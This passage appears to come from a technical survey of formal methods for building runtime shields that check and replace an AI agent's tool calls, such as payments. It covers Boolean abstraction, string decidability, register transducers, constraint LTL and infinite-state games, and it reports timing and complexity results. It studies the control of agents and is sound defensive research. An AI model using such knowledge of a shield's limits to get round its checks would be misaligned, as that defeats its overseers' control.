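Rodríguez and Sánchez avoid most of the checks by using the result of each one to skip others. If the solver finds that no input rules out two particular combinations at once, the program skips every row that rules out both. If a row does exist, the program skips every row that contains all of its options and more. They measured the effect on a synthetic family of rules with two variables.

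| Comparisons | Conceivable rows | Time, checking every row | Time, fastest algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 3.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,842 s | 16.5 s |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | no result | 69 s |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10^19 | no result | 402 s |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | no result | 3,596 s |

Even the fastest algorithm takes roughly six to nine times as long with each comparison added beyond five. These times are for the table with dropped rows, so a fully permissive shield takes longer to synthesize.

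Real rules can be easier than this family. The abstraction can handle comparisons that share no variables in separate groups. A group of seven comparisons on one variable, from the rules for a lift, took 32 seconds, and the largest group, with twelve comparisons from a train controller, took about 110 minutes. The synthesis tool then took less than seven seconds on each Boolean formula, so the abstraction takes nearly all the time. A firm would have to repeat the abstraction whenever it changes a threshold, but not while the agent is running.

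The shield is fast during a run. Rodríguez and colleagues tested it on 13 specifications that Wu and colleagues had used in 2019 for an earlier shield over real numbers. It detected violations in a few microseconds and computed a replacement value in 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for the earlier shield. Asking for the value closest to the agent's proposal raised that average to about 0.17 milliseconds. The specifications concern physical control systems, and the lift and train rules come from industry. None involves the arguments of a tool call, which are mostly text.

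### Which tests on strings are allowed

Payees, email addresses and file paths are strings, so it matters which operations on strings meet the condition on the theory.

A finite automaton can read two strings side by side, letter by letter, and check whether they are equal, whether one begins with the other, and whether each matches a given regular expression. From such automata, a program can build new ones for "and", "or", "not" and "there is a string such that", so it can decide every formula built from these tests, however many quantifiers the formula has. The 2008 algorithm for metric first-order temporal logic used the same property when it stored its tables as automata. A shield can therefore handle a rule such as "the file to delete must be inside the folder that the user names in the same step".

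Formulas that join strings together are harder to decide when they contain "for all". Without it, a program can decide whether an equation between joined strings has a solution. Makanin proved this in 1977, and *Formal Languages via Theories over Strings* (2022) adds that it remains true if each variable must also match a regular expression. But the abstraction's queries do contain "for all". *(Un)Decidability Results for Word Equations with Length and Regular Expression Constraints* (Ganesh, Minnes and colleagues, 2013) proves that no program can decide all formulas of the form "for every string there are strings such that ...", even if the rest consists only of equations joined by "and" and "or".

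The proof by Ganesh and colleagues uses the counter machines from the section on register automata. A string can record a machine's whole computation as a sequence of configurations. For any machine, they write a formula stating that every string, read as the record of a halting computation, contains a mistake, such as a wrong first configuration or a step the machine can't take. This formula is true exactly if the machine never halts, which no program can decide in general. Its negation has the form "there is a string such that, for all strings, ...", so the abstraction can't rely on a solver for formulas with joined strings.

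A shield can often avoid joining strings inside the rule. Suppose an agent may write only to the address made up of an employee's name, an @ sign and the firm's domain. A program can build this address first and pass it to the shield as one input, so the rule needs only an equality test.

The same remedy works for numbers written as text. If a tool delivers an amount as the text "300", the program should convert it to an integer before the shield receives it. *Undecidability of a Theory of Strings, Linear Arithmetic over Length* (2016) proves that a theory combining string concatenation, string length and string-to-number conversion is undecidable. The decidability of the quantifier-free theory without the conversion was still open at the time.

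### Replacing the solver with functions

A shield can call a solver during the run, as the controller described in *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* (2023) does. The solver might not finish in time, and it may return different values for the same input, which would be awkward for a firm that has to explain why a payment changed.

*Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) replaces these solver calls with functions computed in advance. In its controller, a partitioner finds the class of the input, a Boolean controller picks a combination, and a provider produces a value with that combination. The provider contains one Skolem function for each pair of class and combination. A Skolem function supplies, for every x, a y with the required property. For example, if y must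 be greater than x, h(x) = x + 1 works.

In our example, when x ≥ 10 and the combination is "y > 9 and y ≤ x", the constant function 10 works. The function h(x) = x returns the largest permitted value instead. A function can also take the agent's proposal z as an input and return the nearest permitted value, which here is the larger of 10 and min(z, x). With x = 10 and z = 11, the result is 10, as in step 5 of the run. For the amount cap, the function is min(z, 500). If an engineer asks for something the rule makes impossible, no function exists, and the engineer finds out before the controller is in use.

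In a test with 100,000 repetitions of a short input sequence, the provider took 2.9 microseconds per step with functions and 169 microseconds with a solver. On larger specifications, the functions were 50 to 60 times faster. This hardly changed the total time, because the prototype's partitioner took 28 milliseconds on average to find the input class in either version. Rodríguez and colleagues expect the partitioner to be easy to speed up.

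Repeatability matters more for payments. On a fixed input sequence, the functions always returned 2, while the solver returned a different permitted value in 20 of the 400 steps where more than one value was allowed. On the larger specifications, 2% to 15% of the solver's outputs deviated from the expected ones. AEval, the tool that computes the functions, accepts only linear arithmetic, so the functions can be used for amounts but not yet for strings. Preparing the largest specification, which has 36 comparisons, took two and a half hours.

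### Explaining why no shield exists

When the synthesis tool reports that a rule is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy, but this strategy can be a large automaton from which the rule's author learns very little. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for short examples of how the environment wins.

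The simplest explanation is a fixed list of inputs that defeats every possible answer. Take the rule about bills again, but suppose the agent must now cover bills of any size. To look for a list of two bills, we write out the rule for two steps and ask a solver whether this formula is true:

∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁ ¬(y₀ ≥ x₀ ∧ y₁ ≥ x₁ ∧ (y₀ > 300 → y₁ ≤ 200))

One solution is a bill of 301 dollars followed by one of 201. The first payment must exceed 300, and the next must then be both at least 201 and at most 200. The firm can see from these two numbers what is wrong with its policy, and it can respond by capping the bills that the agent handles, as in the earlier version. The search starts with lists of length one and extends them step by step, so it finds the shortest explanation of this kind.

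Some unrealizable rules have no such list, because the environment can win only by reacting to the system's answers. In an example adapted from the paper, if x is from 5 to 9, the next y must be above 9 when the current y is negative and at most 9 otherwise. If x is from 10 to 15, y must be below x, and if x is above 15, y must be above x. The environment begins with 7. If y is negative, it then plays 10, and the system needs an integer above 9 and below 10. Otherwise it plays 18, and the system needs an integer that is at most 9 and above 18. The explanation is a small function from the system's answers to the environment's inputs, and its formula alternates between "there is" and "for all" at every step.

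Rodríguez and colleagues prove that every explanation the search finds is correct, but a rule may be unrealizable even if the search finds no fixed list. The search for reacting strategies is complete for safety rules, so given enough steps it succeeds for every unrealizable one. It is also much slower than the search for a fixed list. On 16 variants of industrial specifications, searching up to 100 steps for a fixed list took 8 to 14 seconds, not counting the abstraction. Searching up to 10 steps for a reacting strategy took six to ten minutes in most cases, and about an hour or more in three. Both searches used the faster version of the method, which applies Boolean abstraction and then a solver for quantified Boolean formulas.

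Explanations can also reveal that the model of the environment is unrealistic. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a drone that must avoid obstacles in the wind. In one explanation, the turbulence is so strong that no manoeuvre helps, while another depends on the wind reversing from one step to the next. The engineers can then decide whether to forbid such winds in the specification. A firm could likewise specify that users never approve, revoke and approve again within seconds, but it would have to be sure that this is true.

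### Only values from the same step

A rule in this logic, such as "a payment above 300 is followed by one of at most 200", can link different steps because a finite game can record whether an amount was above 300. The game can't store the amount itself or a name, so the logic can't express the rule about the last confirmed payee.

In the workaround from the first section, a program stores the earlier value outside the game and passes it in as an input. This does not make the shield stricter than this rule requires, because the shield can refuse any payment and so does not need to know the next name in advance. But when the promised payment and approved total rules apply together, the workaround makes the shield refuse every promise. To allow the safe ones, the game itself must carry values from one step to the next. Winkler (2025) notes in *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended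 Version)* that realizability then becomes undecidable, even if the rules only compare integers with each other and with constants.

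## Synthesis with memory for data values

Registers are enough memory for a game that tracks names, because the shield only has to store a name and compare it later. A budget also has to be increased and decreased, so tracking it requires variables and arithmetic.

### Register transducers

A register transducer is a register automaton that produces an output for every input. *Synthesis of Data Word Transducers* (Exibard, Filiot and Reynier, 2021) defines it by finite sets of input labels, output labels, states and registers, and a transition function. In each step, the transducer reads a label and a value, and compares the value with the contents of its registers. The label, the state and the results of these comparisons determine the next state, the output label, which registers store the input value, and which register then supplies the output value. Because every output value comes from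 a register, the transducer can repeat a value it has read but can't create a new one.

A register transducer used as a shield takes the user's messages and the agent's proposals as input and outputs the calls to execute. One state and one register r are enough to track the last confirmed payee, if we again leave out amounts and harmless calls.

| Input | Comparison | Register | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
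| confirm(p) | any | store p in r | no payment |
| pay(p) | p equals r | unchanged | pay the name in r |
| pay(p) | p differs from r | unchanged | no payment |

Registers save memory even when the list of payees is finite. Under the promised payment rule, promises to three different people can be open at once. An ordinary finite machine needs a separate state for each set of three names, so 10,000 payees require about 167 billion states. A register transducer needs three registers and a few states. Exibard (2021) makes the same argument in *Automatic Synthesis of Systems with Data* about a drinks machine that takes orders from several customers at a time.

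There are two synthesis problems for such machines. Unbounded synthesis sets no limit on the shield's memory. Most results on it concern transducers with any finite number of registers, and some concern arbitrary programs. In register-bounded synthesis, the input is a rule and a number k, and the task is to find a transducer with at most k registers and any number of states.

### A finite game over comparisons

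When the number of registers k is fixed, a finite game without actual data values can replace the infinite one. Each input becomes a label plus the result of comparing the value with the k registers. There are 2^k possible results if the only test is equality. Each output becomes a label, a set of registers to overwrite, and the name of the register to output.

A play of this game represents all the data words on which a transducer could make exactly these moves. The shield wins the play if all those data words satisfy the rule. Some sequences of comparisons are impossible. For example, if two registers hold the same name, the next name can't equal one and differ from the other. A play with such a sequence represents no data words, so the shield wins it.

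Exibard and colleagues prove that a transducer with k registers can keep the rule exactly when a finite machine without registers can win this game. The two are the same machine, with tests such as "equals register 1" read as letters. If the rule is a universal register automaton, an ordinary automaton can recognise the plays that the shield loses by guessing a data word that breaks the rule and then discarding its values. The size of this automaton is at most proportional to n · 4^((r+k)²), where n is the number of states of the rule's automaton and r its number of registers. The second factor is 256 for two registers in total and 4.3 billion for four. The game requires a deterministic automaton, and making it deterministic can add another exponential increase in size.

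In the game for the last confirmed payee with k = 1, the shield must make every proposed payment to the latest confirmed payee and no other payments. The position records how r relates to that payee.

| Position | Environment's move | Shield's safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| nobody confirmed | confirm | store the name |
| nobody confirmed | pay | no payment |
| r is current | confirm, same name as r | no payment |
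| r is current | confirm, another name | store the name |
| r is current | pay, same name as r | pay the name in r |
| r is current | pay, another name | no payment, and keep r |
| r is out of date | pay, another name | none |

In the last row, suppose that r holds Ada but the user has since confirmed Bo. The move "pay, another name" covers both pay(Bo), which the shield must allow, and pay(Cy), which it must block. The shield has to respond to both in the same way, so one of the data words that correspond to this play violates the requirement. The first two positions therefore form the winning region, and the shield stays inside it by storing every confirmed name. This strategy is the transducer in the first table.

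The requirement to let legal payments through is essential. If the rule only prohibited payments to anyone but the latest confirmed payee, a shield could satisfy it by blocking everything, or by paying Ada in response to pay(Bo) when Ada is the latest confirmed payee.

### How hard synthesis is

In the table, ExpTime is the class of problems that can be solved in time at most exponential in a polynomial of the input's length, and 2ExpTime is the class of those that can be solved in time at most doubly exponential in such a polynomial. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

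| Rule written as | Tests on values | Unbounded memory | At most k registers | Payment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finite automaton | predicates on one call | ExpTime-complete | no registers needed | amount cap |
| deterministic register automaton | equality | ExpTime-complete | 2ExpTime | last confirmed payee, promised payment |
| deterministic register automaton | order on the rationals | ExpTime-complete | 2ExpTime | none |
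| deterministic register automaton | order on the natural numbers | undecidable (exponential time if one-sided) | 2ExpTime | none |
| universal register automaton | equality or either order | undecidable | 2ExpTime | revoked payee |
| nondeterministic register automaton | equality or either order | undecidable | undecidable, even for k = 1 | none |
| constraint LTL | equality or order on the rationals | decidable | 2ExpTime-complete | last confirmed payee, promised payment |
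| constraint LTL | order on the natural numbers | undecidable | 2ExpTime-complete | none |
| register automaton with addition | order and addition | undecidable | undecidable | approved total |

If the rule is a deterministic register automaton, the two players can move directly on its graph, the environment choosing the input transitions and the shield the output transitions. Some paths in the graph may be impossible to follow with actual values, so the algorithm first splits each state according to which registers hold equal values. This can multiply the number of states by an exponential factor. The method works only if every output value the rule requires is already in one of its registers. If the shield wins, it needs no more registers than the rule has, so one is enough for the last confirmed payee and three for the promised payment. Exibard and colleagues prove that if some program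 can satisfy such a rule over names, a register transducer can too. According to Exibard's thesis, this is not true for the order on the rationals.

For universal automata, the unbounded problem is undecidable because the number of registers needed can't be known in advance. In the proof, the environment sends a list of names of any length and then a marker. The system must then either repeat every name on the list forever or output a run that a given universal automaton A accepts. No fixed number of registers is enough to repeat every possible list. But if A accepts some run with m different names, the system can store the first m names of the list. It repeats a list of up to m names forever, and for a longer list it outputs the accepted run with the stored names substituted for the original ones. A accepts this run too, because the substitution doesn't affect acceptance. A suitable transducer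 therefore exists exactly if A accepts at least one run, which no program can decide in general.

For nondeterministic automata, synthesis remains undecidable even when the number of registers is fixed. In the proof, the rule asks the system to output the next two labels after a marker in swapped order, but allows it to copy them unchanged if a given automaton accepts the text before the marker. The system can't swap them, because it would have to output the second label before receiving it. It can only copy them, which is always allowed exactly when the automaton accepts every text. No program can decide whether a given automaton does so.

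### Order on the natural numbers

Amounts in whole dollars have a smallest value and gaps between them, and both make synthesis harder. *Church Synthesis on Register Automata over Linearly Ordered Data Domains* (Exibard, Filiot and Khalimov, 2020) shows that the players can use the gaps to simulate a counter machine. To add one to a counter that stands at 4, the system has to choose the new value. If it chooses 6, the environment can expose the mistake by choosing 5, which lies strictly between the old value and the new one. If it chooses 5, there is no such number. The system can thus win only by simulating the machine correctly until it halts, and no program can decide whether a given counter machine halts. The simulation fails over the rationals because there is always another number between any two.

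The problem becomes decidable again if only the environment chooses numbers and the system answers from a finite list. Exibard and colleagues call such games one-sided, and solve them in time exponential in the number of registers. The game is one-sided if the shield can only allow or block a call. It is also one-sided if the shield outputs the content of a register, because the shield only chooses which register. If approve(s) limited each payment to s dollars, rather than the sum of all payments, a rule automaton with one register and the test "at most" could express the limit, and the one-sided method would apply.

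Who wins can also depend on whether the numbers have gaps. In an example from Exibard and colleagues, the environment names a maximum and must then supply ever larger numbers below it for as long as the system asks. It can always do this with rational numbers, but it eventually runs out if it is limited to natural numbers.

A play can be impossible even though every finite part of it is possible. Suppose x and y are natural numbers, y never changes, and x falls at every step except at resets, when it returns to y. If x never falls more than 100 times between resets, y = 100 works. If the stretches between resets grow without limit, no value of y is large enough. A finite automaton can't recognise this kind of impossibility.

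*Synthesis over Regularly Approximable Data Domains* (Exibard, Filiot and Khalimov, 2021) solves register-bounded synthesis with an automaton that may accept some impossible plays but is exact on plays that end in a loop. This approximation doesn't change the answer, because a finite machine that loses any play of the approximate game also loses one that ends in a loop. The time is doubly exponential in the number of registers, as it is when data values are compared only for equality. The method also covers strings compared by whether one is a prefix of the other, so it applies to a rule that a file path must lie in a folder named in an earlier call.

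### Constraint LTL

Constraint LTL extends LTL with comparisons between values that are a fixed number of steps apart. The expression x⁽²⁾ stands for the value that x will have in two steps. Dauvier, Filiot and Reynier, in *Register-Bounded Synthesis from Constraint LTL*, give this example, where x is the input and y the output:

G(x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ y⁽¹⁾)

If the output must be at least the current input and may never decrease, a transducer with one register can meet the specification by storing the largest input so far and outputting it at each step.

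This logic can express the promised-payment rule directly, because the payment must come within three calls of the promise. The last confirmed payee can be any number of steps back, so we give the shield an extra output m to store the name. We require m to equal the new name at each confirmation and its own previous value at every other step. Payments must go to the payee named in m. The formula then only compares neighbouring steps. This doesn't work for the revoked-payee rule, because no fixed number of extra outputs can hold every revoked name.

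In 2026, Dauvier and colleagues proved that register-bounded synthesis from constraint LTL is 2ExpTime-complete for equality, the rationals with order and the natural numbers with order. The same holds for integers, tuples of integers and strings with the prefix relation. Synthesis from ordinary LTL is already 2ExpTime-complete, so the infinite alphabet does not raise the complexity class. Without a bound on the registers, the problem is undecidable for the natural numbers with order.

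For equality and for the rationals, the formula may also mention inputs that the transducer can't observe, and the problem stays 2ExpTime-complete. For example, a shield's rule could refer to payments that other people make from the same account and that the shield can't observe. The shield has to satisfy the rule whatever the hidden values are.

### The revoked payee with k registers

Bounding the number of registers makes synthesis decidable, but the revoked payee rule requires unbounded memory. Suppose a shield with k registers answers every proposed payment with "allow" or "block", and the user has revoked k + 1 people. Like a deterministic register automaton, the shield can't distinguish a revoked name it no longer stores from one that has never come up. It must therefore block every payment to a name outside its registers, so at most k payees can still receive money.

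This restriction is permanent. A later name that matches no register could be one of the revoked names the shield has lost, so storing it doesn't make it safe to pay. Confirming the payee doesn't help, because the rule doesn't allow a revocation to be undone. From this point on, the set of people the shield can pay can shrink but not grow.

Suppose the firm has 10,000 payees and the shield has ten registers. If the shield used all ten for revoked names, it would make no mistakes through the tenth revocation, but at the eleventh it would have to block everybody. If it instead kept four registers for regular payees, then at the seventh revocation it could still allow payments to those four, out of the 9,993 payees the rule permits.

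If the shield must allow every payment to anyone the user hasn't revoked, register-bounded synthesis returns "impossible" for every number of registers k. Exibard's thesis covers this requirement too, since it extends the 2ExpTime result to universal automata that can guess a value, and guessing lets the automaton detect a blocked payee whom the user never revoked. A program that tries k = 1, then k = 2 and so on would find a transducer if one existed, but for this requirement it would search forever.

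The MFOTL monitors described earlier avoid the problem because their table of revoked names can grow. A shield with such a table blocks the revoked payees and nobody else, and it requires no synthesis.

Some rules that need more than a fixed number of registers still require synthesis even when the system has a table that can grow. *Synthesis over Regularly Approximable Data Domains*, by Exibard and colleagues, describes a rule under which every client who requests a resource must eventually get it for two consecutive steps. If a new client asks at every step, the number of clients waiting eventually exceeds any fixed number of registers. An unlimited table could store all their names, but the system would still need a strategy for serving them because it can't simply refuse.

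### Games over program variables

Tracking the approved total requires addition, which none of the decidable cases for registers cover. The alternative is to describe the game as a program. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) uses a finite set of locations, input variables that the environment sets in each turn, and program variables that the system updates. A formula on each transition defines which updates are legal. The variables can hold any integer, so one of them can hold the remaining budget.

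Enforcing only the approved total doesn't require solving a game, since the shield can always block a payment, but enforcing it together with the promised payment rule does. Let b be the number of dollars left and m the number of payees with an open promise. We assume that the shield can replace a call and that the user may act between any two calls. We then look for the states in which the environment can force a violation.

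- If no promise is open, the shield can refuse every new promise and every payment, so it is safe.
- If one payee has an open promise and b is 0, the environment wins, because the user can simply approve nothing more before the deadline.
- If one payee has an open promise and b is at least 1, the shield is safe. It holds back one dollar and, if necessary, pays it in the last permitted call. A new approval can't take this dollar away, since every approval is for at least one dollar.
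- If two payees have open promises, the environment wins whatever b is. The user can replace the current approval with approve(1), and one dollar can't pay two people.

The winning region is therefore the set of states where m = 0, or m = 1 and b ≥ 1. At run time, the shield only has to compare numbers. With 400 dollars left and an open promise to Ada, it allows payments to others of up to 399 dollars. It refuses a promise to Bo in that state, although 400 dollars would seem enough for both. A firm that finds this too strict can add the assumption that every new approval covers at least one dollar per open promise. The winning region then becomes b ≥ m.

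#### When the computation doesn't stop

A solver finds such regions by working backwards from the bad states, as in the finite games of the first section. The set it builds is called an attractor. In the payment game the computation ends quickly, because every promise expires after three calls. In other games it may never end. Suppose a bank charges an unavoidable fee of one dollar per turn, nobody deposits money, and the balance must never become negative. The attractor gains the balance 0 in the first round, 1 in the second, and so on. The environment wins from every balance, but the computation never ends because it adds only one balance per round.

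Attractor acceleration replaces the infinite sequence of rounds with one proof step. In the example, the balance falls by at least one dollar per turn, so it eventually becomes negative, and the solver can add all balances to the attractor at once. Finding such an argument automatically is hard because it must hold against every move of the other player. Solving these games is undecidable, so no method always succeeds.

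Some proofs that the system wins need more than one quantity. In an example from Heim and Dimitrova, the system must bring a counter y to zero. It can lower y when another counter x has reached zero or when the environment permits this. Otherwise it can only lower x. Each time y falls, the environment resets x to any number. The system still wins, because in every turn either y falls, or y stays the same and x falls. Earlier tools fail on this small game. Heim and Dimitrova's method first finds simple arguments, such as "x falls", and then combines them.

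The method can also reuse an argument. In another example, the solver has to show in about 200 nested computations that the system can finish the same loop, each time with a slightly different target. Once the solver has a summary with the target as a parameter, each remaining computation takes a single step.

#### Other solvers and their results

*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) distinguishes solvers that work directly on the infinite game from those that translate the problem into ordinary LTL for existing tools. Several of the translating solvers start from formulas in temporal stream logic modulo theories, which can test stored values and state how they change, for example that the budget becomes the budget minus the payment. Maderbacher and Bloem's 2022 procedure solves a finite abstraction and refines it where it is too coarse. For the payment game, the refinement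 would have to add the fact that paying 399 out of 400 dollars leaves one dollar, which the workaround from the first section loses.

*Issy* (2025), a tool by Heim and Dimitrova, accepts specifications that combine games with temporal logic and works directly on the infinite game. Their newer method extends it, and in their experiments the extended version solved games that the earlier tools could not, while remaining competitive with them overall. These results are encouraging for budget rules, which need only linear arithmetic, but they don't show whether the solver will finish on a particular firm's rules. The solver runs before the agent starts, so even if it never finishes, it can't delay a payment.

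A game has only a fixed number of program variables, so they can't replace the table of revoked names. But a shield can combine the game with the table. If a revocation cancels any open promise to the revoked payee, the game only has to track the budget and the open promise, while a growing table blocks payments to revoked names. The shield can also enforce the amount cap, since a one-dollar payment is always below it. This covers four of the five rules. If the shield also enforced the fifth, the rule about the last confirmed payee, the user could confirm Bo right after a promise to Ada, which would forbid the payment that the promise requires. Every promise would again be a losing move unless the firm also wrote an exception for that case.
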